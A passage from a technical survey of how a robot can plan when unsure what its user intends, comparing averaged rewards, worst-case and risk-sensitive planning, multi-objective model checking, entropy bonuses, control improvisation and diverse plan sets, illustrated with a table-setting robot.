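Maximizing the mean reward selects a and c, which makes the Euclidean norm of the losses 1 under either function. With a and d, both losses occur under R, so the expected norm is only ½ √(1² + 1.1²) ≈ 0.74. This problem does not arise if the agent always starts in the same state, as the table-setting robot does.

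Averaging also requires the candidate reward functions to share a scale. Multiplying one of them by ten doesn't change the best policy for that function, but it makes the function's influence on the mean ten times larger. Shah and colleagues avoid this by scoring every formula as 1 or −1, which assumes that a mistake is equally bad whichever formula was intended. This seems reasonable for placing plates and cutlery, but less so if one reading of a command sends the robot across a wet floor.

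### What averaging ignores

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) rejected the averaged reward for a reason unrelated to scale. In their setting, a designer writes a reward function for a robot and tests it in a few environments. Because the designer may have forgotten something, the robot treats the function as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as a definitive statement of it.

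Their test world is a grid of squares with dirt, grass, a target and sometimes lava. The reward of a path is w·φ, where φ counts the squares of each kind on the path and w gives each kind a weight. The designer writes the weights w̃ with a lava-free training world in mind. The probability that the designer really wants w is then proportional to

P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here φ̃ is the average count for the paths the robot takes in the training world when it follows w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Weights are probable if the written reward leads to behaviour in the training world that scores well under those weights.

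No path in the training world crosses lava, so the weight of lava affects neither the exponential nor Z(w), and the evidence leaves that weight as uncertain as it was in the prior. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the mean weight of lava is zero, and a robot that plans with the mean weights walks through lava whenever that is the shortest way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in their appendix that, in general, maximizing expected reward amounts to planning with the mean weights, which discards the uncertainty they set out to compute.

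They use worst-case planning instead, with weights sampled from the distribution, and compare two versions. The first looks for the path whose total reward is highest under the sampled weights that are worst for that path. This is no longer an MDP, because a path's reward doesn't break down into rewards for its squares. The second takes the worst weights separately for each square. Each square then has a fixed reward, so the robot is again planning for a single, pessimistic reward function. The second version worked better in their tests. They suspect the sampling is responsible, because the second version only needs some sample to have a bad weight for lava, whereas the first needs a single sample with bad weights for every dangerous kind of terrain.

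In test worlds with 5% lava, the robot mostly avoided the lava, even when its only features were 50 raw sensor readings per square, none of which marked lava as such. It did less well when the designer's reward was based on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to infer the weights from behaviour planned using those labels, which was harder because the labels are not a linear function of the raw readings.

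Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of worst-case planning: the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a giant pot of gold. The result also depends on where zero lies on each candidate's reward scale. If the scales are shifted so that one action is worth zero under every candidate, the robot chooses that action unless an alternative is better under all of them. The same shift doesn't affect the choices of a robot that maximises expected reward. Formulas have less of this problem because they all use the same two scores, one for "satisfied" and one for "violated".

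The lava example is not a clear case against averaging, though. If a designer thinks an unknown surface has a 10% chance of a reward of −100 and a 90% chance of a reward of 1, the mean reward is −9.1, and a robot that plans with that mean stays away. Lava looked harmless on average in the grid world only because the prior treated good and bad surprises as equally large. When the prior reflects the stakes, averaging is enough to make the robot cautious. Worst-case planning helps designers who can't write down such a prior, which may be most of them.

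*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds on inverse reward design but goes back to planning with the mean of a distribution over the true reward. A designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment, and the method combines them into that distribution.

### Between the average and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the user choose a point between these approaches. Their method, BROIL, maximises

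λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)].

ψ(π, R) is the expected return of the policy π if R is the true reward function. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst reward functions for that policy. With α = 0.95, these are the functions that make up the worst 5% of the probability. At λ = 1 only the mean counts, and the averaging identity applies. At λ = 0 only the worst cases count. The problem can be written as a linear program, and Brown and colleagues report solving cases with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

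One of their examples is a factory machine that ages through four states. In each state the owner can replace parts, which is expensive, or do nothing, which is usually cheap but occasionally ruinous, especially for an old machine. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior over these costs and set α to 0.99. At λ = 1 the best policy never replaces anything. As λ falls, the policy starts to replace parts with some probability. At λ = 0 it sometimes replaces them in states 2 and 3 and always does in state 4. Randomizing helps because a policy that mixes the two actions has a moderate cost under every reward function instead of a very high cost under a few. Brown and colleagues found that giving up a little expected return greatly improved the worst cases.

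In the other example, an agent sees one demonstration, which avoids red squares. From some squares that the demonstration never visits, the shortest way out leads through red, and the agent doesn't know how bad red is. The best policy for the mean reward takes this shortcut. Another version of BROIL measures returns relative to the demonstrator's, and for small λ it never enters red. Because the demonstrator also stayed out of red, an agent that enters it could fall far behind the demonstrator if red is very bad.

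The agent imitates the demonstrator as a hedge only where it is unsure. A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), points out that an agent that is confident about some states can visit the good ones more often than the demonstrator did and the bad ones less often. It can therefore outperform a poor demonstrator while still acting cautiously elsewhere.

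In the example with the red squares, Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with two earlier methods by their returns over the sampled reward functions, and BROIL did better on both the mean and the worst cases. However, BROIL had directly optimised these returns, which were calculated under the agent's own belief, so the comparison doesn't show whether that belief is wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that an evaluation should use the beliefs of the designer or a third party, since the agent's prior is part of what is being evaluated. The dinner-table experiment meets this standard because its 9,920 and 19,997 valid runs were valid by the true specification, which ranked only fourth in the belief.

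### What a single reward function can't express

Two kinds of limit apply to planning with one reward function, and memory removes only one of them.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. They considered tasks given as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of executions. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also found polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable reward if one exists and report when none does.

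One of their counterexamples, which has two states and two actions, can be described as a dinner. A robot serves two guests in turn, and it may leave out the napkin for one of them but not for both. Three of its four possible policies are acceptable, and all three should count as equally good. If leaving out only the first napkin is as good as leaving out neither, that omission doesn't reduce the total reward. The same is true of the second napkin. Leaving out both then doesn't reduce the total either, so any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable one optimal. A reward can rank the unacceptable policy below the others if the acceptable ones may differ in value. With a penalty of 1 for each missing napkin, the acceptable policies score 0, −1 and −1, and the unacceptable one scores −2.

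One bit of memory, which records whether the first guest went without, solves the problem without this compromise. Abel and colleagues excluded rewards that depend on the history, partly because such rewards are hard to learn in general. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) mentions later work by Abel and others in which a richer state resolves such a counterexample. The automaton in PUnS is a richer state of this kind, and it stays finite for safe and co-safe formulas.

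Another of their counterexamples is a preference between two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. Memory can't help here, because the two policies produce exactly the same executions. No formula can distinguish them either, since formulas are evaluated on executions.

The remaining limit concerns how a planner combines several goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider an agent with several reward functions and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns under each. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the given rewards does. Each formula in a belief supplies one such reward on the product MDP, so the theorem applies to rules for a belief as well. It covers expected satisfaction and the three other criteria in PUnS, all of which are weighted sums. With a few trivial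 exceptions, it excludes rules such as these:

- Maximise the success rate for the formula that the policy serves worst.
- Count the formulas for which the success rate reaches a given threshold.
- Maximise the success rate for one formula, and use another only to break ties.
- Maximise the success rate for one formula while keeping another above a threshold.

Adding memory doesn't change this, because a success rate is a property of a policy and no record of a single execution, however detailed, contains it. These criteria are non-linear, and the best policy for them may have to choose at random.

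The worst-case rule does reduce to a single reward if one formula always has the lowest success rate, which happens when the candidates are nested. On the small table, every execution that satisfies φ₁ also satisfies φ₂, so no policy can have a lower success rate for φ₂ than for φ₁. Planning for the worst case is then the same as planning for φ₁.

Skalse and Abate say a reward expresses an objective only if it ranks all policies correctly, including the bad ones. They argue that imperfect policies must be ranked correctly because training seldom finds the optimum in a complex environment. A weaker requirement is that the reward make a particular policy optimal, and some Markov reward does this for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. A designer who already knew the best policy for a worst-case rule could write a reward for it if it were deterministic, but would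 have no planning left to do.

They also note a parallel with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about groups of people. Suppose that a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A robot that follows some other rule for the culinary experts who disagree about the table, such as helping the least satisfied expert, therefore has to give up one of these conditions.

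### When the robot learns during the task

The averaging identity requires that the probability of an execution doesn't depend on the intended formula. This fails if the person reacts while the robot is working. Suppose the robot can hold up an object before putting it down, and the person nods or shakes their head. The robot holds up the plate and gets a nod with probability 0.8. After a shake of the head, it holds up the fork, and after another it knows that the glass goes first. If the person never makes a mistake, the robot always succeeds. It asks 1.2 times on average, so even if we subtract two percentage points of success for each question, the plan is worth 0.976, compared with 0.80 for putting down the plate at once.

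A robot that averages the scores in advance would never ask. R̄ says nothing about nods, so holding up the plate looks like a waste of time. The robot has to keep the formulas separate and update their probabilities. If h is the whole history, including the person's reactions, the expected score is the average over histories of

Σ_φ P(φ | h) R_φ(h).

This is the same average as before, but with the updated probabilities. The problem becomes a POMDP in which the intended formula is the hidden part of the state. The best policy can still be deterministic, since the robot needs to remember what it has learned but need not act at random. Shah and colleagues' product MDP does not include this learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer questions would be the key to using their distribution well, but left this to future work.

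An example by Marklund and colleagues shows how much can depend on such evidence. They study what they call specification uncertainty, in which a designer could write their preferences down as a program given enough time, but until then doesn't know which program is right. The world in their example is a 48 by 48 grid. One square is the best and another the worst, and the reward fades with distance from each. Both squares are equally likely to be anywhere, so the reward averaged over their possible positions is zero on every square. Any agent whose movements are unrelated to the true reward function therefore has an expected return of zero.

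The actual state of the world does have such a connection, because people have already been improving it. In the example, it starts near the best square, and people keep moving it closer even without an agent. The expected return is then about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position alone. An agent that plans with the averaged reward can't detect this difference, although the square it is on is good evidence of what people want.

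The identity also assumes that each execution is scored separately. If the robot may lay three tables and only the best counts, starting all three with the plate is no better than laying one, and the value of the set is no longer the sum of the values the tables would have alone.

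## When a random policy is better than a fixed one

A robot that maximises a weighted average of its scores on the candidate goals has no reason to act at random, because some fixed plan always does at least as well as a random choice among plans. A random policy can be better only if the user wants something a weighted average can't express, such as a minimum success rate for every goal, protection against the worst case, or variety for its own sake.

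### A minimum success rate for every goal

A server with two clients may have to answer one client's requests less reliably to answer the other's more reliably. If its owner maximises an average of the two reliabilities, the server may neglect one client altogether. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, let the owner set a target for each client instead. Their algorithm takes an MDP, formulas φ₁, …, φₖ and a target probability rᵢ for each. It decides whether any policy satisfies each φᵢ with probability at least rᵢ, and produces one if it exists.

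Their simplest example is a single choice among three actions, with two goals:

| Action | Probability of reaching goal 1 | Probability of reaching goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| a₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No single action meets targets of 0.55 for goal 1 and 0.25 for goal 2. But an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between a₁ and a₃ reaches goal 1 with probability (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55 and goal 2 with probability (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25.

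An agent can mix any two policies by tossing a coin at the start to choose which one to follow. So if it can achieve two pairs of probabilities, it can also achieve every pair on the straight line between them, which makes the set of achievable pairs convex. In the example, the outer edge of this set runs from a₁ through a₃ to a₂ in two straight pieces. This edge is the Pareto curve, where the agent can't do better on one goal without doing worse on the other.

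An agent that maximises a weighted average can always choose a corner of the curve, and a deterministic policy is enough to reach any corner. For example, if goal 1 is the intended one with probability p, an agent that maximises expected satisfaction chooses a₃ for every p between 0.375 and about 0.83. Reaching the points between the corners requires randomness, and an agent has a reason to prefer them only if it uses targets or some other non-linear criterion.

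Etessami and colleagues find the policy with a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose constraints and objectives are all linear. Its main variables are y(s, a), the expected number of times that the agent is in state s and takes action a there. For a final state s, y(s) is the probability of ending in it. With α(s) as the probability of starting in s, the constraints are:

- For every state that isn't final, Σₐ y(s, a) = α(s) + Σₛ′,ₐ′ T(s | s′, a′) y(s′, a′). The agent leaves a state as often as it starts there or enters it.
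- For every final state, y(s) = Σₛ′,ₐ′ T(s | s′, a′) y(s′, a′).
- For every goal i, the values y(s) of the final states that count as reaching it add up to at least rᵢ.
- No variable is negative.

If these constraints have a solution, the policy is π(a | s) = y(s, a) / Σₐ′ y(s, a′). It is random in every state where more than one action has a positive y.

Shah and colleagues' product MDP has nearly the right form, because the final state of the automaton records which formulas the robot has satisfied. A designer who has compiled a belief could set a target for each formula and solve one linear programme. Unlike Q-learning, the linear programme requires known transition probabilities.

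Suppose the user who asks for the table "in the usual order" sets success rates of at least 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three readings (plate, fork or glass first, with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05). The programme then has one state and three actions:

y(plate) + y(fork) + y(glass) = 1, with y(plate) ≥ 0.6, y(fork) ≥ 0.2 and y(glass) ≥ 0.1.

A robot with a fixed first object satisfies one reading every time and the others never, so it misses two of the targets. A robot that draws its first object meets all three, and it has a probability of 0.1 to spare. If it adds this to the plate, it starts with the plate, the fork and the glass with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and does what the person wanted with probability

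0.8 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.595.

Always starting with the plate would achieve 0.80. Meeting the targets lowers this by about 20 percentage points, which is a large loss if the belief describes one person's intention. The targets make more sense if the three readings are the wishes of three groups of people, each entitled to some share of correct tables.

When the goal is to reach a final state, the policy has to be random but doesn't need memory beyond the current state. Tasks that go on forever can require both randomness and memory. Etessami and colleagues give an example equivalent to a robot that can keep returning to one room or move to another room for good. The user wants both outcomes to have a positive probability. A deterministic policy rules one of them out. Under a random policy without memory that gives the robot some probability of leaving on each visit, the robot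 almost surely leaves eventually, so returning forever has probability zero. The robot succeeds if it tosses a coin once, on its first visit, and remembers the result. PUnS excludes endless tasks.

The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP. It is doubly exponential in the length of the formulas in the worst case, which is no worse than for a single formula. Computing the whole Pareto curve is harder because, even with two goals, the number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states. Etessami and colleagues therefore approximate the curve to any accuracy the user chooses. PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, later included the techniques from the 2007 conference version of their paper.

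### Preparing for the worst reading

A user who doesn't want to set a target for each reading can ask for the highest success rate that holds for every reading. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, describe this kind of problem as a game. The agent chooses a policy to get the best result it can guarantee, and an opponent then chooses the reward function from a given set. They compare it with rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock loses to an opponent who notices the pattern.

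At the dinner table, any fixed first object has a success rate of 0 under two of the three readings. If the robot picks the first object uniformly at random, the success rate is one third under every reading. The robot can't guarantee more, since the three rates add up to 1. The linear programme can also find the policy with the highest guaranteed success rate if the designer replaces all the targets with a single unknown z and maximises z.

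The worst-case success rate ignores how well the robot could have done on each goal, which worst-case regret takes into account. When every reading can be satisfied with certainty, as here, the two criteria agree: the regret for a reading is 1 minus its success rate, and the uniform draw limits it to two thirds. In the example with a₁, a₂ and a₃, the highest achievable probabilities are 0.6 for goal 1 and 0.8 for goal 2, and the criteria lead to different policies:

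| Policy | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Lowest probability | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always a₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| a₃ three times in four, otherwise a₂ | 0.375 | 0.575 | 0.375 | 0.225 |

Always choosing a₃ gives the highest guaranteed success rate, so planning for the worst case doesn't always require randomness. The mixture gives the lowest worst-case regret, which is 0.225 for either goal. Choosing a₂ more often would raise the regret for goal 1, and choosing it less often would raise the regret for goal 2.

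Neither criterion uses the belief's probabilities, so the result depends heavily on which formulas are on the list. Adding the reading "the napkin goes first" with a probability of 0.001 makes the uniform draw put the napkin first at a quarter of dinners, and the plate's share falls from a third to a quarter. A designer using a worst-case criterion should first remove readings too improbable to deserve protection. Another option is a compromise between the average and the worst case, such as the one Brown and colleagues use for the ageing factory machine, where the best policy also randomises.

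### After the draw

The random policy gives every reading a one-third chance of success, but only before the draw. Once the robot has drawn the fork, a person who meant the plate will certainly get a wrong table. The draw also lowers the overall probability of a correct table from 0.80 to 0.33, and for one dinner with one person, it is hard to see what the person gains in return.

The case for choosing at random is stronger when the robot lays many tables. Suppose a manufacturer sells the same robot to a thousand households, 800 of which want the plate placed first, 150 the fork and 50 the glass, and the robots can't find out which household wants what. If every robot always places the plate first, 800 households get the right table every evening and 200 never do. If each robot instead picks one of the three uniformly at random each evening, about 333 households get the right table on any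 given evening, and each household gets it about one evening in three. Whether this is better depends on how much the manufacturer cares about the 200 households that the fixed choice would always fail.

The robots could achieve the same shares without randomness by starting with the plate one evening, the fork the next and the glass the third. Choosing at random is safer than this rotation if something else repeats on the same schedule. For example, a guest who comes every third evening would always find the same order. An opponent who knows the rotation can also exploit it.

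Repetition also matters when the robot can try again. In one of the problems that Eysenbach and Levine study, an agent has a belief p over which execution is the right one and keeps trying until it succeeds. If its policy produces the execution τ with probability π(τ), and τ is right, it needs 1/π(τ) attempts on average. The expected number of attempts is therefore

Σ p(τ)/π(τ),

which is smallest when π(τ) is proportional to the square root of p(τ). For the three readings, this gives:

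| How the robot chooses its first object | Plate | Fork | Glass | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always the plate | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| uniformly | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3 |
| with the probabilities in its belief | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 |
| in proportion to their square roots | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 2.27 |

The robot that always starts with the plate does worst because it never succeeds if the person meant something else. But the calculation assumes that the robot follows the same policy on every attempt and learns nothing from its failures. A robot that remembers its failures can try the plate, then the fork, then the glass, which takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.25 attempts on average and requires no randomness. Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the problem with a doctor who prescribes one medicine after another until the patient recovers, but a sensible doctor remembers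 which medicines have failed. The square-root rule suits an agent without such a memory, or a group of agents that can't tell one another what they have tried.

The comparison also bears on the puzzle in psychology that Eysenbach and Levine start with. People and many animals choose each option about as often as it is rewarded, instead of always choosing the one rewarded most often. In one experiment that Eysenbach and Levine cite, Yale students nearly always did this, while rats almost always chose the best option. A robot that chooses its first object as the students did does worse on a single attempt than one that always starts with the plate.

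### What an entropy bonus protects against

Many reinforcement learning methods produce random policies by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. In a state s, the entropy is H = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s). It is 0 for a deterministic policy and largest when all actions are equally likely. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, or MaxEnt RL, maximises

J(π) = E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ))],

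where α sets the weight of the bonus. In a problem with a single choice, the best policy for this objective is the softmax with temperature α. In longer tasks, it also takes into account how much choice the agent will have later.

Researchers had often suggested that such policies cope better with surprises. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a version of this claim for changed rewards, with α = 1. They consider an opponent who looks at the policy and replaces the reward function r with another one, r̃, subject to a budget ε:

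E_π[Σₜ log Σₐ exp(r(sₜ, a) − r̃(sₜ, a))] ≤ ε.

The integral over actions becomes a sum when the number of actions is finite. Lowering an action's reward uses up more of the budget, and raising it uses up less. For policies that give every action a positive probability, the theorem equates the lowest return the opponent can force with the MaxEnt objective J(π). By the definitions above, the lowest return is J(π) − ε, but the constant ε doesn't change which policy is best, so improving J still improves the guarantee.

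To see what the set contains, consider the three readings again, with a score of 1 for the right first object and 0 for a wrong one. The averaged reward is 0.8 for the plate, 0.15 for the fork and 0.05 for the glass. The best MaxEnt policy for this reward starts with the three objects with probabilities 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24. Working out the budget that the opponent needs for each reading gives:

| Reward that the opponent switches to | Budget needed | Expected score of the policy |
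|---|---|---|
| the averaged reward, unchanged | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| reading A, the plate goes first | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| reading B, the fork goes first | 1.31 | 0.26 |
| reading C, the glass goes first | 1.33 | 0.24 |

A budget of 1.33 covers all three readings, and for this budget the theorem guarantees a score of at least J − ε = 1.49 − 1.33 = 0.16. The policy scores somewhat higher than this on the three readings because the guarantee also covers harsher rewards that nobody had in mind. The uniform draw guarantees 0.33, so a designer who can list the alternatives gets more protection by solving the worst-case problem directly. The entropy bonus is useful when there is no such list, but the designer then doesn't choose what it protects against.

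In tasks with several steps, the set of rewards also depends on the policy. The budget limits the average change over the states that the policy visits, so the opponent can drastically change the reward in a state that the policy rarely reaches. The guarantees for two policies therefore cover different sets of rewards.

Eysenbach and Levine extend the result to changes in the dynamics. They trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal and then put a barrier in the way. The policy from standard reinforcement learning always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier. The MaxEnt policy used many routes, some of which still worked. To guarantee this robustness, however, the designer has to train on a modified, more pessimistic reward, which can be hard to compute without a model of the dynamics. They also found that the policies were robust only when the entropy bonus had a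 fairly large weight.

A large weight on the bonus makes the robot at the table less likely to do what the person wanted. With α = 1, that probability is 0.45. With α = 0.1, the robot starts with the plate more than 99% of the time and has almost no protection against the other readings. The bonus also never reduces the probability of an action to zero, so a MaxEnt policy sometimes puts the fork on the small table, however harmful that may be. Eysenbach and Levine noted in their earlier paper that many researchers train with the bonus and then evaluate a deterministic version of the policy, which suggests that they want the bonus more for training than for the random behaviour.

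### Demanding variety outright

A jazz musician who improvises on a melody stays within the harmony, keeps the tune recognisable most of the time, and doesn't play the same thing twice. Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, turn these three demands into a formal problem. An improviser is a random procedure that produces finite sequences of symbols, such as notes, movements or the objects that a robot lays on a table. It has to meet three constraints:

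- **Hard constraint:** every sequence satisfies a specification H.
- **Soft constraint:** a sequence also satisfies a specification S with probability at least 1 − ε.
- **Randomness constraint:** every sequence that satisfies H has a probability between λ and ρ.

The upper limit ρ keeps the improviser from repeating itself too often, as a musician would want. The lower limit λ gives every permitted sequence a chance to occur. This matters in fuzz testing, where a tester sends a program many different inputs to try to trigger a bug.

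Whether an improviser exists depends only on two numbers. Let I be the set of sequences that satisfy H, within given limits on their length, and let A be the subset that also satisfies S. Fremont and colleagues prove that an improviser exists if and only if

- 1/ρ ≤ |I| ≤ 1/λ,
- (1 − ε)/ρ ≤ |A|, and
- |I| − |A| ≤ ε/λ.

The condition (1 − ε)/ρ ≤ |A| is needed because the sequences in A must have a total probability of at least 1 − ε, and none of them may have a probability above ρ. The other conditions follow from similar counts. If all the conditions hold, a simple improviser works. It tosses a biased coin to choose between A and the rest of I, then draws uniformly from the chosen part.

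For the dinner table with eight objects, H could be the true specification, in which the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl go down in that order. This permits 6,720 orders. Suppose there is also a doubtful custom that the fork goes down before the spoon, and the user wants the robot to follow it at least 90% of the time. By symmetry, half of the valid orders follow the custom, so |A| = 3,360. The soft constraint then requires 0.9/ρ ≤ 3,360, so the smallest possible cap on the probability of any single order is ρ = 0.9/3,360, or about 1 in 3,733. The robot achieves this cap by drawing uniformly from the 3,360 orders that follow the custom with probability 0.9, and uniformly from the other 3,360 with probability 0.1. Each order that breaks the custom then has a probability of 1 in 33,600.

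A softmax policy offers no such guarantee, because its temperature doesn't fix how often the robot breaks a rule or repeats an order. Better estimates wouldn't solve this. Suppose the robot knows the true specification and its estimates are perfect, so that all permitted next objects are exactly tied. The softmax then chooses uniformly among them at each step, but this doesn't make the orders equally likely:

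| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| the five free objects, then dinner plate, small plate, bowl | 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1 in 720 |
| dinner plate, small plate, bowl, then the five free objects | (1/6)³ × 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1 in 25,920 |

Each particular order that starts with the five free objects is 36 times as likely as one that ends with them. To make all orders equally likely, the robot must choose each object with probability proportional to the number of valid ways to finish afterwards. There are 2,520 ways to finish after the dinner plate and 840 after each free object, so the robot should start with the dinner plate with probability 2,520/6,720 = 0.375, not 1/6. Fremont and colleagues use this kind of counting for specifications in the form of deterministic automata, where it takes polynomial time. The method suits PUnS because its automata are deterministic. For nondeterministic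 automata, where one sequence can have several paths, counting is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

### Opponents, chance and cost

The original version of control improvisation assumes that the improviser alone determines the sequence. In *Reactive Control Improvisation*, Fremont and Seshia (2018) let the improviser take turns with an opponent, and all three constraints have to hold whatever the opponent does. Counting the permitted sequences is then no longer enough, and the paper therefore defines the width of a set of sequences as the number of different ones that the improviser can make possible against any opponent. For example, if a person hands the robot the eight objects one at a time, 6,720 orders are still valid, but the robot can produce only the one that the person has chosen. The width is at most 1, so the robot cannot vary the order.

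In their main example, a patrol drone has to visit four locations on a 7 by 7 grid within 30 moves, without colliding with another drone that may be hostile. With probability at least 3/4, it must also avoid visiting any of the four locations twice. Their algorithm found a controller that follows any given sequence of moves with probability at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹². They point out that multi-objective model checking may also produce random policies, but only as far as the targets require it, and that it provides no way to make randomness itself a requirement.

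Treating everything outside the robot's control as an opponent often makes the robot too cautious. In *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues (2021) allow the environment to behave randomly as well as adversarially. In their example, a regulator tests a new delivery drone by flying a second drone near it. The second drone must never collide with the delivery drone, must visit four houses within ten minutes with probability at least 0.8, and should otherwise be as unpredictable as possible. If the regulator assumes that the delivery drone might do anything, the second drone has to keep its distance and the test reveals little. Estimating from data how often the delivery drone turns around allows the second drone to vary its behaviour more.

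This version replaces the cap on each sequence with a minimum for causal entropy, which adds up the entropy of the agent's choices given what it knew when it made them. Randomness in the surroundings therefore doesn't count as variety. Because entropy is an average, a policy can have high entropy and still repeat one sequence often, so a user who wants to prevent that still needs a cap. For example, a robot that lays the table in one particular order half of the time, and otherwise draws uniformly from the remaining 6,719, has more than 7 bits of entropy, as much as a robot that draws uniformly from about 160 orders.

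A policy can also choose among many sequences and still show little variety. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) gives the example of a security robot that can patrol through either a large room, by a million different paths, or a small one, by a thousand. If the robot chooses uniformly among the paths, it enters the large room 99.9% of the time, and an intruder can easily guess where it will be. The paper's method therefore lets the designer label each sequence, for example by room, and limit both the probability of each label and the probabilities of the sequences that share it.

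The method also replaces the soft constraint with a limit on expected cost. Under a soft constraint such as "the cost is at most 5", a path with a cost of 6 is as bad as one with a cost of 100,000. To keep the expected cost low, the method first favours the lowest-cost sequences within each label, as far as the randomness limits allow, and then the lowest-cost labels.

### Doubtful clauses as soft constraints

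A belief over specifications could supply the constraints for an improviser. Clauses that occur in every likely formula would become hard constraints, and doubtful clauses would become soft ones. If the formulas that contain a doubtful clause have total probability c, and the robot breaks the clause with probability ε, this clause makes the table unacceptable with probability cε. A user who accepts a risk δ can therefore set ε = δ/c. If the custom about the fork and the spoon is a real rule with probability 0.2 and the user accepts a 2% risk, then ε is 0.1. The robot then has to follow the custom 90% of the time, as in the example above.

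It would be a mistake to set the frequency equal to the clause's probability and follow the custom only 20% of the time. The table would then be unacceptable with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, a risk the robot could avoid entirely by always putting the fork down first.

If several clauses are doubtful, the risk is at most the sum of their cε values, so the user can divide δ among them. *Control Improvisation with Probabilistic Temporal Specifications* (Akkaya, Fremont and colleagues, 2015) used several soft constraints, each with its own error bound. Its system switches the lights in an empty house on and off to make it look occupied, while limiting the probability of exceeding a given power consumption in each hour. But Fremont and colleagues later showed that several soft constraints make the problem #P-hard even for deterministic automata. Their linear programme for this case has a variable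 for every combination of constraints that a sequence might satisfy, and the number of combinations doubles with each new constraint.

The version by Gittis and colleagues would avoid splitting the formulas into clauses. The designer could define an order's cost as the total probability of the formulas it violates. The expected cost then equals the probability of an unacceptable table, and a single limit δ covers the whole belief. PUnS's compiled automaton already computes this cost at the end of each execution, since under expected satisfaction an order with score R̄ has cost (1 − R̄)/2.

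Such a calculation also reveals the price of variety. For the custom with a probability of 0.2, the relation between the accepted risk and the smallest possible cap is:

| Accepted risk of an unacceptable table | How often the robot follows the custom | Smallest cap on any one order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | always | 1 in 3,360 |
| 2% | 90% of the time | 1 in 3,733 |
| 10% | half of the time | 1 in 6,720 |

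The robot has 3,360 orders that carry no risk, and accepting a wrong table one time in ten only doubles that number. A user who only wants the robot to be unpredictable is therefore better off making the custom a hard constraint too. Breaking the custom occasionally is useful mainly as a way to get feedback from someone who is watching.

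## Offering a small set of different plans

A robot that lays the table without asking has to commit to one plan. If it can show the person two or three plans beforehand, only one of them has to be right. People who can't fully describe their preferences can often recognise a plan they like. In *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2012) therefore compute a set of plans and let the user pick one. They keep the set small because every plan takes time to compute and the user has to look through them all.

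### When the planner knows nothing about the user

Without any information about the user's preferences, Nguyen and colleagues look for k plans that are all at least a distance d apart. They define distance in several ways. The simplest compares the sets of actions, A(p) and A(p′), that two plans contain:

δ(p, p′) = 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(p′)| / |A(p) ∪ A(p′)|.

The action-based distance between two plans is 0 if they use the same actions and 1 if they have none in common. Another version compares causal links, in which one action produces a fact that another needs. A third compares the plans' states step by step and averages the differences.

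The choice of distance matters when setting the dinner table. Every order of placing the same eight objects uses the same eight actions, so the action-based distance between "plate first" and "fork first" is 0. The state-based distance does depend on the order.

The method assumes that users are less likely to like two plans equally if the plans are far apart. Nguyen and colleagues show why offering distant plans would then help, using an example of five plans, of which the user likes two best, two less and one least. A pair of plans that the user likes equally contains a favourite with probability 1/2, compared with 3/4 for a pair that the user likes to different degrees. But if the user cares about something that the distance barely reflects, a diverse set is no more likely to contain a favourite than any other.

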